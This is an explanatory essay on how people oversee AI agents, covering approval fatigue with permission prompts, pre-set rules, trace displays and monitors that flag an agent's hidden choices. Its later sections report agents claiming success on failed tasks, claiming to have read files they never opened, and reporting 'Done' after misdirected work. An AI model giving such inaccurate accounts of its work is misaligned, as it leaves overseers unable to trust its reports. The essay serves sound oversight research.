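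Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reading them. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

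The decline is consistent with people tiring of approving things, but it could also reflect which testers remained. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those still present after 50 may have been less careful from the start.

The early figure is arguably more troubling. Testers who had seen few requests in that session still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from the session can't explain those misses. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from work, and others may not have understood the command. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage.

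Approving requests without reading them properly can be a reasonable use of time. Suppose reading a request properly takes 10 seconds, clicking through it takes one, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user would have to spend an extra two and a half hours, on average, to find one dangerous request. Most people won't do that, and warning them about the danger doesn't make the reading any faster. If a grocery agent asks only once a week, before paying, the extra nine seconds are trivial.

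Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share grows with experience. That growth could reflect well-founded trust, habit, or both.

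Software that learns from approvals can't easily distinguish preference from fatigue. A shopper who has accepted the cheaper oat milk five times may not like it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in summer 2026 and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about permission depended on how risky an action was, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They also looked less closely when they were short of time. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission system shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

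Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that people who delegate a task become worse at overseeing it, because they get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare moment when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that training models on feedback from inattentive users may teach the models that their mistakes were acceptable.

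The position paper takes much of its evidence from programming, essay writing and older kinds of automation. Someone who hasn't visited a grocer's site for six months would probably still recognize oat milk, but may no longer know the site's prices and would have trouble noticing that a basket was £15 too expensive.

### Rules that users set in advance

If people can't give every request their full attention, they could make some decisions once and let software apply them. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and personal data. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls *overreach*.

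One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model reviewed each action. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules cut the number of requests per person from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them up.

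The group that wrote rules produced 140 of them, four per person, so it had 35 members. They faced 245 overreaching actions in total, and the agent carried out 148 of these (60%). Given the reported differences, this implies rates of about 40% for people who approved every action and about 46% for the automated reviewer.

Only 15 of the 148 went through because of an "allow" rule. A person had approved the other 133. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act, and they usually approved the action when asked.

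It isn't clear why people who set their own rules said yes more often than people who had to approve everything. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have taken a request that followed their own rule as a sign that everything was working. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show the reason.

An absolute ban would have worked even if the user wasn't paying attention when the agent acted, but such bans are hard to write for everyday tasks. For example, a shopper can't forbid a grocery agent to spend money. They could forbid it to use their work card, but Yan's four categories didn't allow a rule that narrow.

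### Fewer requests, chosen by risk

The usual reply is that agents ask about too many things, and that users would have the energy to read what they approve if agents asked only when something important was at stake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that agents ask only before actions that change something, so an agent might interrupt the user before placing an order but not before reading a page.

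There is some support for this. In Tang and colleagues' study, people accepted most of what the agent did without much thought, but nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, such as before placing an order. Claude Code's users, who approve 97% of individual requests, reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan comes up less often than a permission request and contains more to disagree with. (Rejecting a plan may only mean wanting a different one, so the 39% isn't a rate of catching dangerous actions.)

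People also seem to catch more bad requests when bad requests are common:

| Test | Setting | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | Simulated everyday tasks | 39% | About 60% |
| scalex.dev | Timed programming game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Anthropic | Programming test | One request per session | 13.6% |

This fits the idea that people look harder when they expect to find something. If an agent skipped the harmless requests, a larger share of the rest would be bad, and people might catch a higher proportion of the bad ones. However, the tests differ in nearly every other respect. Yan's participants judged everyday consequences, while Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command.

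Yan's rules group is a difficult case for the reply. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran without a request, and none of those five was overreach. The rules therefore removed mostly harmless requests, as a risk-based system aims to do. Seven of the remaining 13 actions were overreach. Participants saw fewer requests, and a larger share of them were for overreach. They still approved more of the overreaching actions, so cutting the number of requests evidently isn't enough by itself.

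Even so, a risk-based system doesn't need to improve users' attention much to be worthwhile. The share of bad actions stopped is the share the agent asks about multiplied by the share of those the user refuses. Operator's filter asked 92% of the time when it should have. With a filter that good, people who refuse 13.6% of bad requests when asked about everything would have to refuse 14.8% to stop as many bad actions, and people who refuse 60% would have to refuse 65%. If they refused no more often than before, they would lose a little protection but have far fewer requests to click through.

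The content of each request probably matters as much as the number of requests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research on cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion. Interruptions helped only when people really engaged with them instead of clicking out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want developers to add friction at strategic points.

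For the grocery order, that could mean a payment screen with no card selected, so that the shopper has to choose one. Choosing a card requires looking at the options, whereas a shopper can click "Approve" without noticing which card the agent picked. The extra tap would take a second or two a week. If a coding agent added a similar step to each of 50 requests in a session, people would soon look for the setting that turns it off.

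## How showing the agent's work changes reliance

A shopper can reject the wrong card or the wrong milk only if they know the agent chose it. Agents therefore show users a *trace*, a record of the agent's plans, actions and reasons, with screenshots. The trace of a grocery order might have 40 entries, such as "Opened last order" and "Selected Thursday delivery", many with a screenshot of the page.

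Showing the agent's work is meant to encourage *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But a trace of the agent's steps can also make people more likely to accept the work whether or not it is right. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong, while links to sources could improve their judgment.

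One reason is that a trace mostly describes a method, and a sensible method can produce a wrong answer. An agent might open the last order, refill the basket, replace missing items and pick a Thursday slot, just as the shopper would have done, but the basket may be wrong because the last order was for a party. A reader who finds nothing odd in the steps has checked the plan, but not how well the agent carried it out.

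### The price of aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (February 2026), reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks. The tasks and several remarks match those in the Magentic-UI paper, so these are probably the same sessions and shouldn't count as independent evidence. What is new is how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result:

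| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare aquarium passes with daily tickets | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added by the agent, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes if they visited four times. The calculation is simple:

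$$\text{saving} = 4 \times \text{tickets for one visit} - \text{annual passes}$$

The hard part is the ticket price. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If the estimate is $5 too high for one child, the calculated saving is $20 too high. Only three participants noticed that the price was an estimate, and none of them found the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, the same agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to get the resident price, so the agent's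 assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout.

Ticket prices also varied by day. The three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. They could hardly have specified this in the request, because they didn't know prices varied. People's standards for a good result change as they see results, which researchers call *criteria drift*. Other participants added dishes to the pizza order after seeing the menu or asked for a different output format. One wanted a table comparing several vendors after the restaurant's site caused trouble.

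Criteria drift makes errors harder to count. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors. Criteria drift also means that even a better agent's work would need checking. For example, an agent can find every price on the aquarium's site and still lack information about whether the family goes on weekends.

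### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three shorter displays:

- The **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order, connected by arrows.
- The **citation** display gave a written justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to annotated screenshots.
- The **specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

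The researchers made the displays by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace included a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the specification showed a check mark for that requirement.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then reviewed finished research tasks and judged whether each answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

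| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

The specification seems to work best, but each display was tested on its own three tasks, and the errors in the flowchart's tasks may have been harder to spot. When the agent's answer was wrong, each display did better than the next by only three judgments. People also took longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the trace may explain some of its advantage.

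The participants' explanations of their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. Others trusted an answer because the display included evidence for it, though some of them hadn't opened all the screenshots.

Hiding the process didn't solve the problem, because people then struggled to see where the answer came from. Some participants had caught errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step or taken a route they wouldn't have taken. A summary of the process helps people notice a missing step, but it can hide a step the agent did badly.

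### More confidence, but no more errors caught

In the last of the three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

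The researchers report the results as *Hedges' g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\nu - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $\nu$ is the number of measurements minus two. For example, people who recognized a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (For overall accuracy, the researchers used a version of the formula for paired data.)

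| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because people rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. People who missed a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The green check marks may have contributed to this, since some of them were wrong.

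The study had twelve participants, too few to establish how large these effects are. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't show that the interface makes no difference. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors per interface. Some of those misses came from the same participants, but the calculation treats them as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

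*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a study of a working system, found a similar pattern. It first examined 96 recorded runs of web agents. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed only a quarter of those steps to verify the answer. The system uses a language model to pick out the pages that support the answer, then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted.

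In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in nearby Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page without setting up the other filters again.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four of the answers and an ordinary display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the full list of steps.

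| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a correct answer | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence in the final answer (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The gain in speed is convincing, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, because the ratings cover every answer, not only those with missed errors. Still, Zhang and colleagues saw some participants confirm that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept the answer without checking whether those actions were correct. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages the researchers considered necessary, so it may not show the page with the mistake.

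Faster checking is still worth having, but developers shouldn't treat higher confidence as a sign that users are catching more mistakes.

### Silent and visible failures

People may also feel confident because they did check something. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) examines this in programming. In interviews, 12 regular AI users said they checked less after repeated successes. One became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

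The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a *silent failure*, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a *visible failure*, meaning it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants needed a passing check to continue, so they couldn't ignore a visible failure.

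They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had usually made some effort. The table shows how far their checking got:

| Stage | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
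| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects in other ways.) In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds for browsing, someone who catches an agent ordering the wrong milk may check the next order closely but barely check the one after that.

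Participants also saw their results halfway through. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed. Users of browser agents seldom get such clear feedback. They may discover a wrong delivery date only when no food arrives, and may never learn that a better hotel was available.

### What "done" is worth

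A user who doesn't open the trace has only the agent's closing message to judge the result by. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such messages are. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks, some of them in a browser. The agent fully completed 290 and failed 71.

The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. Six other failed runs hit the step limit, and a content filter stopped the remaining one. The agent had an action for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

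The agent succeeded in 80.3% of all tasks. When it claimed success, it was right 80.7% of the time, so reading the claim gave a user almost no additional reason to believe that the task was complete.

The agent's working notes were more informative. In 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, it wrote that something wasn't working or that it needed another approach. Failed runs were longer, which explains part of the gap. In one browser task, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," then reported that it had finished. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

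They also built a monitor that looks for signs of trouble during a run, such as repeated actions and changes of approach. It caught 42% of failures and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. On browser tasks it caught only 22% of failures, because many failed runs ended quickly and looked normal. This kind of alarm can't yet replace checking the result.

Stronger models also overstate what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared their final reports with their recorded actions. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed to have read every file or didn't disclose the unopened ones. Claude Fable 5 did so in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 56 of 59.

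Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These tests involved files rather than websites, and both companies have since released newer models. But a browser agent could similarly say it compared every hotel when it had opened only the first few.

A report can also mislead when most of it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The work never reached the person who needed it. A grocery agent could fill the basket correctly but send the order to an old address.

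A display of the agent's own account is therefore weaker evidence than a display of the pages it opened and the clicks it made.

### Showing the choices behind the result

Most of the errors in the aquarium task came from choices the agent made without telling the user. In October, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) proposed in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that a second AI system, a monitor, should find such choices and show them to the user with the evidence. For the groceries, the monitor might report that the agent chose the thinner oat milk because the usual one was out of stock, and link to the page with both cartons.

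Ordinary software first groups each thing the user asked for with the agent's related actions and response, keeping links to the original entries in the run's record. The monitor then reads this grouped record and identifies the decisions the user should confirm.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on software projects. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to name the decision and cite evidence for it. Eight models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 37–61% of sessions with the sorted record, compared with 34–55% with the raw record. Every model did better with the sorted record, but even the best ones found no correct evidence in about four sessions out of ten.

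A monitor should also stay quiet when there is nothing to report. To test this, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't:

| Monitor | Relevant sessions flagged, raw → sorted | False alarms, raw → sorted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

Luna flagged nearly every session, so its warnings mean little. GLM-5.3 did much better, but if only 10 of 100 tasks contained a decision worth raising, it would flag about five of those 10 and raise 14 false alarms.

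The researchers also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on known problems. In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, but the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall, the share of real cases found, mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy, which rose from 70% to 80% while recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user first. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it, though the researchers ran each version only once.

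None of these tests measured whether people make better decisions when they see the monitor's findings. Given the results with check marks and highlighted pages, we can't assume they do. A user may believe the monitor has found every choice that matters.

The displays differ in what they let a user find out:

| Display | Actions taken | Requirements met | Assumptions made | Information not found |
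|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All recorded steps | The user has to work it out | Somewhere in the text, if at all | Somewhere in the text, if at all |
| Flowchart | Main steps in order | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Citation | Brief account with screenshots | Only as part of the justification | Not listed | Not listed |
| Specification with trace | All steps, linked to the checklist | Listed, but possibly wrong | Listed | Marked as unknown |
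| HANSEL | Pages that support the answer | The user checks them on the page | Visible if they affect a search or filter | No page appears if the agent used none |
| Monitor's findings | Those behind a flagged choice | Departures from the request, if flagged | Those the monitor flags | Can be flagged as unverified |

The specification has the clearest advantage on the aquarium question. It could list "assumes the family lives outside Washington" and mark the youth price as unknown, whereas a flowchart would just show a visit to the ticket page, which looks sensible. But this works only if whoever writes the list recognizes the assumption. In the studies, a researcher wrote the list by hand.

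Participants also wanted to see the options the agent had not chosen. One said that citations lead users down the same path as the agent, so they can check that path but not the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for matters of taste, such as choosing a restaurant, a display could show the options the agent considered at each decision. None of these studies tested such a display. For the grocery order, it would show both cartons of oat milk side by side, so the shopper could pick the thicker one without reading the other 39 entries.
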